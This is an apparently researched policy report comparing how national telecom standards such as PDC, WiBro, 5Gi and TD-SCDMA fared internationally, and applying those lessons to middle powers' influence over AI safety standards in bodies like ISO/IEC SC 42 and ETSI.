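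Poor engineering does not explain why PDC stayed in Japan, because the design used spectrum efficiently. PDC put three calls on a 25 kHz channel, or about 8 kHz per call, while GSM put eight calls on a 200 kHz channel, or 25 kHz per call. PDC's real advantage was smaller than these figures suggest, because GSM withstands more interference and can reuse frequencies more often.

Operators outside Japan had little reason to buy PDC, the Japanese 2G standard. By 1993 GSM had commitments from more than a dozen countries and several competing suppliers, and its customers could use their phones across borders. Japan also arranged its frequencies differently from most countries. Japanese manufacturers could have tried harder to sell PDC abroad, but they had plenty of customers at home. For 3G, DoCoMo found foreign partners before it built its network.

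### Korea made WIPI compulsory

WIPI, the Wireless Internet Platform for Interoperability, was software that let a phone download and run games and other programs. Korean operators used different platforms, so developers had to adapt their programs to each one. The information ministry wanted a common platform and wanted Korea to depend less on Qualcomm, whose BREW platform served the same purpose. Operators, software companies and the research institute ETRI worked on WIPI.

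The American government treated the plan as a trade barrier. In 2004, RCR Wireless reported that the government objected both to WIPI and to Korea's intention to allow only one standard for portable internet service, which later became WiBro. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), WIPI would originally have been the only permitted way to download content to a phone. That would have shut out BREW, which already had more than seven million Korean subscribers.

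The two governments settled in April 2004, in the same week that China postponed WAPI. According to Converge Digest, Korea could require operators to use WIPI, but they could add Qualcomm's BREW or other software on top of it. These terms let Qualcomm keep its customers.

*Wireless Operators in Talks With Nokia, Apple Over Phones* (Kim, 2008) cites a government estimate that more than 40 million Korean phones used WIPI. Kim explains that foreign manufacturers stayed away because Korea made up about 2% of the world phone market and a WIPI phone was no use anywhere else. The Taiwanese company HTC added WIPI to one model, and SK Telecom took the platform to a joint venture in the United States, but neither led to wider adoption. Even in Korea, operators used slightly different versions, so WIPI did not fully solve the problem of moving programs between networks.

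In December 2008 Korea's regulator announced that it would end the WIPI requirement the following April. The Korea Times (2008) attributed the government's haste to American trade pressure, while Engadget reported that the regulator cited the worldwide move towards general-purpose operating systems. The regulator's reason was probably more important, because the 2004 settlement had already dealt with Qualcomm's main complaint. By 2008 Korean operators also wanted phones that WIPI was keeping out, especially the iPhone, which reached Korea in November 2009.

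### WiBro won in the committee and lost with operators

Korea worked on WiBro, its wireless broadband system, through an international committee from early on. The government hoped an early start would let Korean companies profit from their own patents. Korea IT Times' *Assuming Leadership of 4G Standardization* describes a domestic project group that held about 200 meetings, with some 300 experts from 60 companies. In January 2004 the group began working with the IEEE committee behind the WiMAX standard, 802.16, and got Korean technology into that standard. The ministry then endorsed the IEEE standard for WiBro, which made it harder to call WiBro a Korea-only system.

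Samsung, Intel and Motorola were among the companies that wanted ITU to add mobile WiMAX, the international form of WiBro, to its 3G family. China, Qualcomm and Ericsson resisted, but ITU approved the addition by consensus in October 2007, according to an announcement to members of IEEE 802.16. RCR Wireless' *WiMAX approved as IMT standard* reports that the head of the American delegation welcomed the decision as a step towards more spectrum for mobile broadband. The American government had objected to Korea's plans three years earlier, but American companies now had a stake in the technology.

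Korean operators were much less enthusiastic. Kim (2009), in *New WiBro Carriers to Debut*, reports that KT and SK Telecom had just over 250,000 WiBro subscribers after three years, while the government had predicted 1.4 million by 2008. By the end of that year the two companies had spent about 1.2 trillion won on the service, or nearly 5 million won (about $4,100) per subscriber. Neither network could reach half the population.

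Kim writes that the Korean government had "stiff-armed" KT and SK Telecom into the WiBro business. Both companies were still waiting for a good return on their 3G networks and did not want cheap calls over WiBro to reduce their revenue. KT spent about 14% less than it had promised when it got its licence, and SK Telecom spent about 20% less.

LTE was also a more natural next step for the many operators that already ran GSM and W-CDMA networks, because 3GPP had designed it to work alongside them. In early 2011, 195 operators in 90 countries offered mobile WiMAX or planned to, but two of the largest, Clearwire in the United States and Yota in Russia, were already considering a switch to LTE. The Korea Times (2011) reported that Samsung's WiBro revenue had fallen from its 2009 level of 600 billion won and that KT would stop investing in the technology. Samsung and LG could turn to LTE, which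 they had also worked on, but the operators had paid for networks that few people used.

### India changed the test for 5G

The ITU publishes requirements for each generation of mobile systems, invites others to submit designs and has independent groups evaluate them. India got a rural condition into the 5G requirements and then submitted its own design.

The condition is called low mobility, large cell. In ITU's 2017 evaluation guidelines, most users in this test are indoors or on foot, and base stations are 6 km apart, compared with about 1.7 km in the other rural tests. Because area grows with the square of distance, each station has to cover about 12 times as much ground. The test suits a country that wants to connect remote villages with few towers. To qualify as 5G for rural use, a design had to reach the required average spectral efficiency in this test and in one of the other rural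 tests.

TSDSI (2022), the Indian standards body that belongs to 3GPP, says that its members worked on the large-cell condition and 5Gi from 2016. The members included universities, research laboratories and companies, and India's telecom department supported them. *All about Indias own 5G called 5Gi*, an explainer from the government training institute NTIPRIT, shows that they built 5Gi on top of 3GPP's 5G. The designers of PDC, by contrast, had started from nothing.

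5Gi's most important addition changed the signal from the phone to the base station. A phone's amplifier distorts a signal with high peaks, so the phone has to keep its average power down. 5Gi combined a simple form of modulation, pi/2-BPSK, with a filter that lowers these peaks, which lets the phone transmit at a higher average power and reach a more distant base station. This can enlarge the cell, because a phone's transmitter is much weaker than a base station's and often limits the distance between them.

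ITU accepted 5Gi in early 2021, but it also accepted 3GPP's 5G, which had therefore met the rural requirement too. Manufacturers could satisfy the test India had asked for without using the Indian design. 5Gi's supporters could still argue that it covered large cells better than 3GPP's version, but ITU only required a pass and gave no preference to the highest-scoring candidate.

The companies that would have had to pay for a separate Indian standard opposed it. According to Joy (2021), the Cellular Operators Association of India wrote several letters to the telecom department, warning that 5Gi would burden operators and that new chips could make phones more expensive. GSA, an association of equipment suppliers, also told the department about the benefits of a single global standard. Both groups had a commercial interest in avoiding a second version, but the point about cost was reasonable,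 because a chip made for one country, even one as large as India, has fewer buyers to share its development costs.

The two sides reached a deal in December 2021, which 3GPP (2021) describes as an exchange. TSDSI agreed to follow the merged 3GPP specifications in India and to stop updating 5Gi at ITU. 3GPP's radio plenary endorsed two change requests on pi/2-BPSK but withheld final approval until TSDSI had met its side of the deal. 3GPP gave that approval in March 2022. Onsitego reported that TSDSI also asked the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which had been consulting on 5Gi, to abandon adoption of the standard.

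It is harder to say how much India gained. TSDSI presents the outcome as the adoption of an Indian technology, while 3GPP says the change requests clarified its specification of pi/2-BPSK, which sounds much more modest. In Communications Today's *Telecom carriers may enhance coverage once 5Gi, 5G standards merge*, TSDSI's chairman predicts all equipment sold in India, including imports, will meet the Indian requirements, which may be too optimistic. A village gets the longer range only if both its base station and its residents' phones use the new signal, and there seems to be no public count of how many do.

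### Was the test easier to change than the design?

India apparently found it easier to get a condition added to ITU's evaluation than to get 5Gi adopted as a separate standard. The condition required each candidate's engineers to run more simulations, and a company whose design was likely to pass had little reason to object. Adopting 5Gi would have required chipmakers, network suppliers and operators to support a second version for as long as Indian customers used it.

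The test was also less valuable because it required 3GPP to show that its 5G could serve large rural cells but did not require anyone to build them. India would have had more influence over the design if 3GPP's candidate had failed the test, because 3GPP would then have had to change it.

India probably got its technology into 3GPP partly because 5Gi existed as an alternative. ITU's approval gave the government a recognised standard it could have made compulsory, and both operators and suppliers wanted to avoid that. A small change to the common specification removed the risk. A country with a much smaller market could perhaps have got the same rural test into ITU's requirements, but its threat to adopt a separate standard would have worried suppliers less.

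The 5Gi merger is only one case, and much of the credit India gets for it comes from Indian organisations. The merger may have been easy because 5Gi was already so close to 3GPP's design. If India had changed more of that design, it would have had more to gain from a merger, but 3GPP would have had more reason to refuse.

### TD-SCDMA had China Mobile

China shows how much a large home market can help a national standard. The state-owned company Datang developed TD-SCDMA with Siemens. In 2004 China promised the United States a policy of technology neutrality for 3G licences. When it finally issued them in January 2009, it gave each of its three operators a different standard, assigning TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the world's largest operator by subscribers.

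China's TD-SCDMA standard passed 200 million subscribers even though China Mobile, the carrier that used it, offered fewer phones than its rivals and had no official iPhone until January 2014. With that many subscribers, Chinese manufacturers could keep developing phones and network equipment for a standard that almost nobody used abroad. South Korea's WiBro would have had only about a quarter as many subscribers even if everyone in the country had signed up.

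China's size did not make TD-SCDMA spread, and China soon replaced it. For 4G, Chinese companies worked in 3GPP on a version of LTE for unpaired spectrum, which TD-SCDMA also used. China Mobile adopted it in late 2013, and operators in other countries, including India and Japan, used it too. Like India, China had more success abroad with a variant of a common standard than with a separate one.

### What a comparison of 18 cases adds

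Passalacqua (2023), in *Power Shifts in International Standardization*, looks for the conditions that make a country a leading standard setter. The study covers China, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the European countries as a single group. It treats each of the six as a separate case for 3G, 4G and 5G, which makes 18 cases. There are four conditions:

- a great capacity for innovation
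- a large digital economy
- a domestic system that helps government and industry work together
- policymakers who focus on standards

The method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, scores how fully each case meets each condition, then looks for combinations that consistently occur with leadership. The first three conditions together gave the most consistent result, and China and the EU in 5G were the most typical examples. Passalacqua concludes that a strong partnership between government and industry is crucial when countries have similar technology and economic weight. But combining those three conditions is not the only way to lead, since the United States and South Korea needed separate explanations.

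The result fits the Korean and Indian cases better than the Japanese one. Korea's government had a capable partner in Samsung, but it had to push KT and SK Telecom into WiBro. India's government supported 5Gi while the country's operators campaigned against it. Japan's government, main operator and manufacturers cooperated closely on PDC, yet the standard still did not spread abroad.

Four conditions, each either present or absent, allow 16 possible combinations, so the eighteen cases average barely more than one per combination. The cases are also not independent, because China's position in 5G owes a lot to what its companies learned from 3G and 4G. Scoring one case differently could therefore change which combination looks best.

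Passalacqua chose the six powers because they were important in telecom standards, so the study can't show how often smaller or less successful countries met the same conditions and failed. India is missing, and Sweden and Finland appear only as parts of Europe, which hides how small they were. Passalacqua also assumes that companies reflect their home country's preferences, although Ericsson publicly criticised Sweden's ban on Huawei.

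Leadership in Passalacqua's sense also differs from getting a national standard adopted. Korean companies were collecting essential patents on LTE while LTE was driving WiBro out of the market. The study is therefore more useful for explaining how large powers gain influence over a shared standard than for predicting the fate of a standard that one country develops for itself.

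## Why do strong states accept standards written by weaker ones, and does the reason hold for AI safety?

Passalacqua's conditions describe which countries lead, but they don't explain why a country with a large market would ever use a standard that a smaller one wrote. The simplest explanation is that it would lose more by going without a common standard than by accepting the smaller country's. That was true of most telecom interfaces, but it may not be true of AI safety standards, because a model works well without one.

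### How the weaker side can win

Suppose a strong country and a weak one each have to choose a phone standard. The strong country prefers A and the weak one B, perhaps because each country's companies own patents on its preferred standard. Phones built to A don't work on B networks, so if the countries choose differently, neither gains anything.

| | Weak side uses A | Weak side uses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
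| Strong side uses A | Strong 3, weak 2 | Both 0 |
| Strong side uses B | Both 0 | Strong 2, weak 3 |

Once the weak side has committed itself to B, for example by ordering equipment, the strong side gets 2 by using B and nothing by insisting on A, so it uses B. It doesn't need to be sure that the weak side will stick to B. B is the better choice if the strong side puts the chance above 60%, the point at which both choices are worth 1.2 (60% of 2 and 40% of 3).

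The strong side can do the same by committing to A first, so whichever side commits first has the advantage. If neither can commit, one equilibrium is for each side to hold out for its own standard 60% of the time. They then fail to match 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that even the loser gets from an agreed standard. Both sides therefore have a reason to negotiate in a committee.

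The general condition, given by Farrell and Simcoe (2011) in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, is that each side must gain more from sharing a standard than from using its preferred technology alone. Then either standard is stable once both sides have chosen it, and the bonus for winning (1 in this example) only affects how hard each side fights for its own. Economists often take this condition for granted. *The Economics of Networks* treats it as an assumption that fits many industries, but adds that the payoffs from disagreement depend on the industry.

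### Power, organisation and large markets

Political scientists disagree about what decides whose standard wins. Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argues that power mostly decides it. States usually knew they needed common telecom rules and fought over which of several workable versions to adopt. Any version would have been better for everyone than none, so bargaining strength decided which one they adopted. Where strength was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, no common rules emerged. Krasner's clearest examples are radio broadcasting and satellite imaging, in which stronger states "have simply done what they pleased".

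*Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) summarizes Krasner's argument that a strong state can use its power to keep others out of the negotiations, to arrange to move first, or to change what the other side stands to gain through threats and promises. Telecom has examples of moving first and of threats. Products with the American-backed Wi-Fi security standard had been on sale for two years when China's WAPI came to a vote, and American trade pressure got Korea to permit Qualcomm's software alongside its own WIPI. The side that needs an agreement less can also threaten to leave, as American patent owners did at ETSI.

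GSM is harder to explain with this theory, because France and Germany had much larger economies than the Nordic countries and still gave up their design. The Nordic countries may well have had the kind of power that mattered, namely a working network and experienced manufacturers. But if we can identify the relevant kind of power only after seeing who won, the theory doesn't help us predict the next case.

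*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) looks instead at how well a country's standards system fits the international one. ISO and IEC settle the scope of a standard early and expect each national body to present one position. European countries usually have a single national body that can pass on news and work out that position. The United States has several hundred competing organisations, which treat early information as a benefit for their own members.

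Their survey from 2001 and 2002 received 1,385 responses from companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a company can affect the text, 83% of European companies typically knew about a forthcoming standard, compared with less than 70% of American ones. A European company was also about seven percentage points more likely to be "often" involved than an otherwise identical American one. Company size made no difference to involvement after they controlled for other factors. Fewer than 2% of companies in either group often asked a government department to act for them.

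The theory also covers cases where Americans have the advantage over Europeans. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli report that American institutions fit the international accounting body better and that American interests tend to prevail there.

The telecom record supports the point about early involvement. The Dutch and Nordic administrations wrote the GSM group's instructions years before anyone compared designs, and 3GPP's chairs tend to be long-time attendees. A single national voice seems to matter less in 3GPP, where Nokia and Ericsson began on different sides of the dispute over 5G codes. The survey also left out the telecom industry. More importantly, it compares the United States with Europe, which Büthe and Mattli consider evenly matched in power. So although the survey is good evidence that organisation matters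 between equals, it only weakly supports the claim that a small country can use organisation to beat a large one.

Drezner (2005) is more sceptical about small countries, arguing in *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* that great powers still matter most in determining how far national policies converge. A great power here is a state with a large domestic market, since companies will adapt their products to keep selling there. If the great powers agree, a common standard is likely; otherwise the result is rival standards or a global text with little effect.

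This fits second-generation mobile phones, where Europe and the United States did not agree on a standard and both GSM and CDMA won a large share of the world market. It also fits the 2012 Dubai treaty, which passed by a wide margin and changed little. But agreement between large markets doesn't determine who writes the text. The four countries that signed the Bonn agreement on GSM were all large, and they accepted the radio design that the Nordic countries had backed.

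The theories therefore conflict less than they seem. Early and well-organised work helps a country write the text of a standard, as Korea did with WiBro, but states with large markets decide whether products built to that standard become widely used. Those states accept someone else's text when having no common standard would be worse.

### Why commitment may not work for AI

Now suppose the strong side hosts the frontier developers and gets a payoff of 3 from its own safety practice, A, whether or not anyone else adopts it. The weak side has committed to B, which is still worth 2 to the strong side.

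| Strong side's choice | Payoff in telecom | Payoff in AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use B | 2 | 2 |
| Keep A | 0 | 3 |

In telecom the strong side uses B, but in AI safety it keeps A because the weak side's commitment no longer puts any pressure on it. The strong side will accept B only if it would lose more than 1 by refusing, for example through lost sales, and if the threat of that loss is believable. If it would lose 4 but sees only a 20% chance of losing it, the expected loss is 0.8 and it still refuses. At 30% the expected loss is 1.2, and it accepts.

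A developer can train and sell a model without any help from a foreign standards committee, much as a country in Krasner's satellite case can photograph another from orbit without that country's help.

Cheating is also a bigger problem in AI safety than in telecom. Hasenclever and colleagues point out that in a coordination game, such as setting phone standards, a party that secretly breaks the agreement only hurts itself. A developer that skips an agreed safety test, however, saves time and may gain on competitors that run it. Telecom committees write long test specifications to catch mistakes, but an AI safety standard would also need a way to catch deliberate evasion.

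### Does refusing a safety standard really cost so little?

The argument depends on the strong side getting 3 from going alone, and there are good reasons to think this is too high. Different national tests create duplicate work. In Büthe and Mattli's example, American and European regulators specified different crash-test dummies, so manufacturers had to run at least two sets of tests to sell the same car in both places. An AI developer that faced a different capability test in every country would save a lot of staff time, and perhaps weeks before each release, if governments all accepted the result of one test.

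However, the same example shows how long duplication can last. The United States and Europe both took part in the 2004 agreement on a common side-impact dummy, but their regulators were still using different ones when Büthe and Mattli wrote. The extra cost wasn't enough to make either side switch.

Accidents are a stronger reason. A model released in one country can help someone attack a hospital in another, and a serious accident anywhere could lead to restrictions on every developer. Suppose B makes such an accident five percentage points less likely. If the accident would lower the strong side's payoff by 10, B raises its expected payoff by 0.5, which isn't enough to make it switch. If the accident would lower its payoff by 30, the gain is 1.5, and the strong side should accept B without any outside pressure. People disagree greatly about how bad an AI accident could be, so they will also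 disagree about which game they are playing.

A developer that believes the larger number could adopt B's precautions on its own. A common standard also requires its rivals to take them, so nobody falls behind by being careful. Matching brings this gain only if all the main rivals are included. For frontier AI, that means companies in both the United States and China, so Drezner's condition that the great powers agree applies here too.

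The best evidence that developers can ignore safety standards comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They observe that AI "is not like a rail gauge", because different companies' models seldom need to work together. Their interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards, except for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards process. Customers also exert less pressure than in many industries, because the buyers of a general-purpose model are spread across the whole economy.

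Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness in language models as their case study, and countries have different laws and values on fairness. Governments may find it easier to agree that a model shouldn't help someone make a weapon. But even if they agree on a test for this, a developer has to be willing to delay a model that fails it.

The assumption therefore seems about right for a standard that could delay or stop a release, unless the developer expects very damaging accidents. It is probably too pessimistic for a measurement method, because a developer may have little preference between two sound procedures. If B is worth 2.9 to the strong side instead of 2, refusal only has to reduce that side's payoff by slightly more than 0.1.

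### Can a standard keep up with the models?

Delay also affects the two industries differently. A long dispute over a telecom standard holds up everyone's products, but AI developers keep releasing models while the committee meets. So a developer that dislikes a draft standard may be able to get its way by waiting.

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi, and AI capabilities change a great deal in that time. One measure of capability is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, estimates that time horizons on largely software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached about 27 hours.

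| Time to develop the standard | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon would become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 864 hours |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times | About 2,700 hours |
| 36 months | 10 | 1,024 times | About 27,600 hours |

The last figure equals about 14 years of full-time work, and nobody can be confident the trend will continue that long. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact pace. If the doubling time rose to 7.2 months, time horizons would still grow about sixfold in 18 months and 32-fold in three years.

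The doubling time also seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

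Progress may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

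A standard that contains a fixed set of test tasks would probably be out of date before even the shortest of these processes ended. Suppose a committee chooses tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, when the best models can manage 27. At the current pace, models will reach 100 hours in about seven months, long before an 18-month project is finished. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures, so a new delegate who joined at the start might still be learning them at the end. ISO and IEC have faster routes for specifications written elsewhere, but Roberts and Ziosi consider these routes still too slow for AI and more open to capture by companies.

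Standards that set out duties and procedures should last longer. A management standard can require a developer to test each model before release and record who approved it, whatever the model can do. A format for incident reports can also stay in use through several generations of models. A measurement standard can specify how to keep test tasks secret, how hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities, and how to report uncertainty. Someone else can then replace the tasks every few months.

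Roberts and Ziosi recommend a similar division of work. Standards bodies would cover well-established practices, while industry consortia and government AI safety institutes would write the detailed specifications that change quickly. Farrell and Simcoe describe how committees deadlocked over compatibility sometimes do something comparable, agreeing on a framework and leaving the contested parts open.

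A durable standard, however, may not restrict developers very much. A company can follow every step of a testing procedure and still choose easy tasks. Whoever maintains the tasks and decides what counts as a failure would then have much of the influence. Numerical thresholds can restrict developers immediately but are less durable. A compute threshold, for example, becomes less useful as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so it would have to come with a quick way to change it.

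### Six expectations to test

If AI standards follow the telecom pattern, the next few years should bear out most of these expectations:

1. Governments will agree on how to measure a dangerous capability before they agree on how much of it to allow. Phone regulators still have different radiation limits despite a shared measuring procedure, and India found it easier to add a rural test to ITU's 5G evaluation than to get its own design adopted. A common international limit that came before a common test would count against this.

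2. When following a standard would delay a release, frontier developers will follow it only if a regulator or major customer insists. The Dubai treaty had a clear majority but little effect on an industry based largely in countries that refused to sign. If several developers held back models to meet a purely voluntary standard from middle powers, telecom would be a poor guide.

3. Middle powers will do better when the strong side is divided. Britain left the Franco-German camp over GSM, and Siemens gave the German government a domestic reason to change its mind. The clearest counterexample would be a standard that frontier developers and their home governments all opposed at first and later used.

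4. Countries that send the same experts for years will get more than their share of chairs and editors, even if they are small. Experience in the group was a better predictor of who became a 3GPP chair than the person's employer. Anyone with access to attendance lists could check whether the same is true in AI committees.

5. Formal votes will stop disputed AI standards more often than they push them through. When a disagreement over a 3GPP working agreement clearly ended in a vote, the minority won five times out of eight. Regular approvals over the objections of a large minority would contradict this expectation.

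6. A safety standard that one middle power develops for itself will rarely spread, but its amendments to a shared standard sometimes will. Japan's PDC stayed at home, while India got changes to pi/2-BPSK into 3GPP's 5G specifications. A national test that developers chose to run on their models worldwide, without a large market requiring it, would be an important exception.

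## How much influence do smaller states have in the formal AI standards committees?

Middle powers have done well in the formal AI standards committees. They hold most of the posts below the chair in SC 42, the main international committee, and edit most of its documents. Britain turned its code on AI security into a European Standard in only about a year. But very little of this work deals specifically with frontier models, and the companies that train those models rarely have to follow the resulting standards.

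### Three bodies that write AI standards

SC 42 belongs to ISO and IEC. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have their own AI committee, JTC 21, which is writing the standards the European Commission requested for the EU's AI Act. At ETSI, more than 15 groups work on AI, including a technical committee on securing AI. *European standardization in flux*, by Hennessy and Mügge, compares the three as they stood in November 2025.

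| | SC 42 | JTC 21 | ETSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 51 participating and 26 observing national bodies | European national bodies | Companies, governments, researchers and others |
| Experts | More than 800 | More than 1,000 | No comparable figure |
| Who approves a standard | National bodies, with one vote each | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | National bodies for European Standards, the wider membership for specifications |
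| AI documents published or in progress | 82 | 40 | 56 |
| Main subjects | Concepts, management, ethics | Requirements of the AI Act | Telecom networks, cybersecurity |

The document counts are approximate. SC 42's own total for September 2025 was 101, of which it had published 40.

Outsiders can see very little of how these bodies reach decisions. ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login, and some are available only because a national body, such as India's, has posted them online. For all three bodies, there seems to be no public record of how each country voted or which employers the attendees worked for. Roberts and Ziosi used interviews partly because so little public data exists on who proposes and drafts AI standards.

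### Who holds the posts in SC 42?

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 15 posts for convenors, who chair the working groups. The committee's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record 27 reappointments of project editors.

| National body | Convenor posts, September 2025 | Editors reappointed, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | 3 | 0 |
| Japan | 2 | 4 |
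| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 |
| United States | 2 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 |
| Australia, France | 1 each | 1 each |
| Canada, India | 0 | 2 each |
| Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each | 0 |
| Austria, Sweden | 0 | 1 each |

People from outside the United States and China hold 12 of the 15 convenor posts and received 23 of the 27 editor reappointments. The list of editors is incomplete because it leaves out anyone the committee first appointed at that meeting.

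Long service seems to help, as it does in 3GPP. A Canadian convened the group on foundational standards from its creation in 2018 until the end of 2024. When the Japanese convenor of another group stepped down at the same time, the committee replaced him with a Japanese colleague who was already one of its secretaries.

The United States holds the most senior positions. Its national body, ANSI, runs the secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. But Diab was working for Huawei when the committee began, so a post-holder's nationality can be misleading.

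The same doubt applies to many of the middle powers' posts. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) gives the example of an American company with experts in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, who could each join a different national delegation. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that some large technology companies place experts in several national committees, which gives them a say in several countries' votes. Ireland holds more convenor posts than any other country, but it is also the European base of many American technology companies. SC 42's lists give each person's country but not their employer, so they don't show how many of Ireland's convenors, if any, work for those companies.

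SC 42 is fairly typical of ISO and IEC as a whole. The United States Studies Centre found that China held 373 secretariats and convenorships across all ISO committees in 2023, up from 21 in 1998 and the third-highest total of any country. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, still held 84% of the posts. Non-OECD countries other than China shared about 4.5%. In IEC, China had 15 secretariats in 2024, compared with 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States.

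European countries also hold more of these posts than their patents would suggest, while Japan and South Korea hold fewer. So the rich middle powers, especially the European ones, have kept their influence despite China's rise, but poorer countries have gained little. Developing countries make up a third of SC 42's members, but among them only South Africa and China have a convenor.

### What happens when members object?

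SC 42 passed 34 resolutions at its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, 21 of them unanimously. Most of the disagreement was about new projects. The committee considered six requests to hold a ballot on starting one:

| Proposed project | Editor's country | Objections | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing machine-learning models | China | UK, US | 7 |
| Removing personal identifiers from training data | India | US | 1 |
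| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, UK, US | 3 |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, UK | 2 |
| Human-machine teaming | Japan | None | 1 |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | 4 |

All six went to a ballot. By the following September, SC 42 listed model descriptions, the quality of generative AI output and human-machine teaming among its new areas of work. India and China therefore got at least one project each onto the agenda despite objections from the United States and Britain.

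That is real influence over the agenda, but opening a project is much easier than finishing one. Opening one takes the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five of them have to provide experts. The eventual draft can still fail. If all 51 participating members and nobody else voted, 13 noes would defeat it.

The Versailles resolutions are also a weak test of the expectation that formal votes will block disputed AI standards more often than they push them through. No proposal drew more than four objections, so the majority never had to override a large minority.

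Brazil abstained on all six requests. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that members from the Global South often abstain because they have smaller delegations and participate less in the discussions. India is an exception. The interviewees also said that efforts to include more people had a drawback, because newcomers sometimes reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled.

### How a British code became a European Standard

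The British government published a draft code of practice on the cyber security of AI in May 2024 and asked for comments. The final version, published in January 2025, had 13 principles covering the whole life of an AI system, from training staff about security threats to disposing of old data and models safely. The government intended from the start to take the code to ETSI.

ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same 13 principles in April 2025. National standards bodies then approved a European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI announced in January 2026. Britain had proposed the text, and a British consultant chaired the ETSI committee that handled it. The code's structure remained almost unchanged throughout the process.

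Britain had done this before with its 2018 code on the security of internet-connected consumer products, which became an ETSI specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Finland and Singapore used the standard for product security labels, and Britain later made some of its main requirements compulsory. In both cases the British government brought a nearly complete text to a committee that had no strong rival text. The Nordic and Dutch administrations gained a similar advantage in GSM by writing the working group's instructions.

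The subject also made agreement easier, because most of the code applies ordinary security practice to AI, such as tracking assets and checking suppliers. Companies already do much of this, so they had little reason to oppose the code. Britain also kept its place in ETSI after leaving the EU, although national bodies in the EU have the main say over standards that the Commission requests.

EN 304 223 has limited force. The British code is voluntary, and Hennessy and Mügge found no ETSI standard on AI that was due to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. EN 304 223 also deals mainly with protecting AI systems from attackers, so a developer could follow all 13 principles and still release a model that helps its users attack others.

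### Korea and Singapore write the testing standards

SC 42's work on testing is closer to what governments usually mean by AI safety. Much of it comes from ETRI, the Korean research institute that learned CDMA from Qualcomm in the 1990s. An ETRI researcher, Jeon Jong Hong, proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems. Jeon edited it with Stuart Reid, a British testing expert whose company grew out of ETRI. ISO and IEC published it in November 2025, after five years of work.

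The document adapts an existing series on software testing by adding tests of training data and of the trained model, including checks for bias, inputs designed to fool the model, and declining performance after release. The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* calls it the first core standard on AI testing that Korea initiated in SC 42. The document is a technical specification, which ISO uses when experts don't yet agree enough for a full standard.

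Jeon's overview describes which kinds of test to consider, but the detailed tests come from elsewhere. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports that 42119-2 and its companion on verification, 42119-3, both cite its benchmarks as examples. A tester who follows the Korean-led text may therefore use tasks that the consortium wrote.

ETRI also proposed and edits 42119-7, a document on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* gives a starting date of April 2025 and places the project in a joint working group whose two convenors are British. The group plans to finish in December 2027, 32 months after the project began. If the time horizons of AI models keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double about nine times in that period.

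42119-7 may last longer because it sets out procedures rather than particular attacks. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* describes guidance for all types of AI system on how to plan a red-teaming exercise, identify lines of attack and report the findings. But an evaluator could follow this guidance without looking for a frontier model's most dangerous capabilities.

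Singapore says it proposed a related project on generative AI, 42119-8. In April 2026 it hosted SC 42's plenary, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) described the proposal as the first international standard of its kind. SC 42's members had finished voting on whether to start the project ten months earlier, on 10 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The public project entries don't name the proposer or editor, so the claim that Singapore proposed it rests on Singapore's own account.

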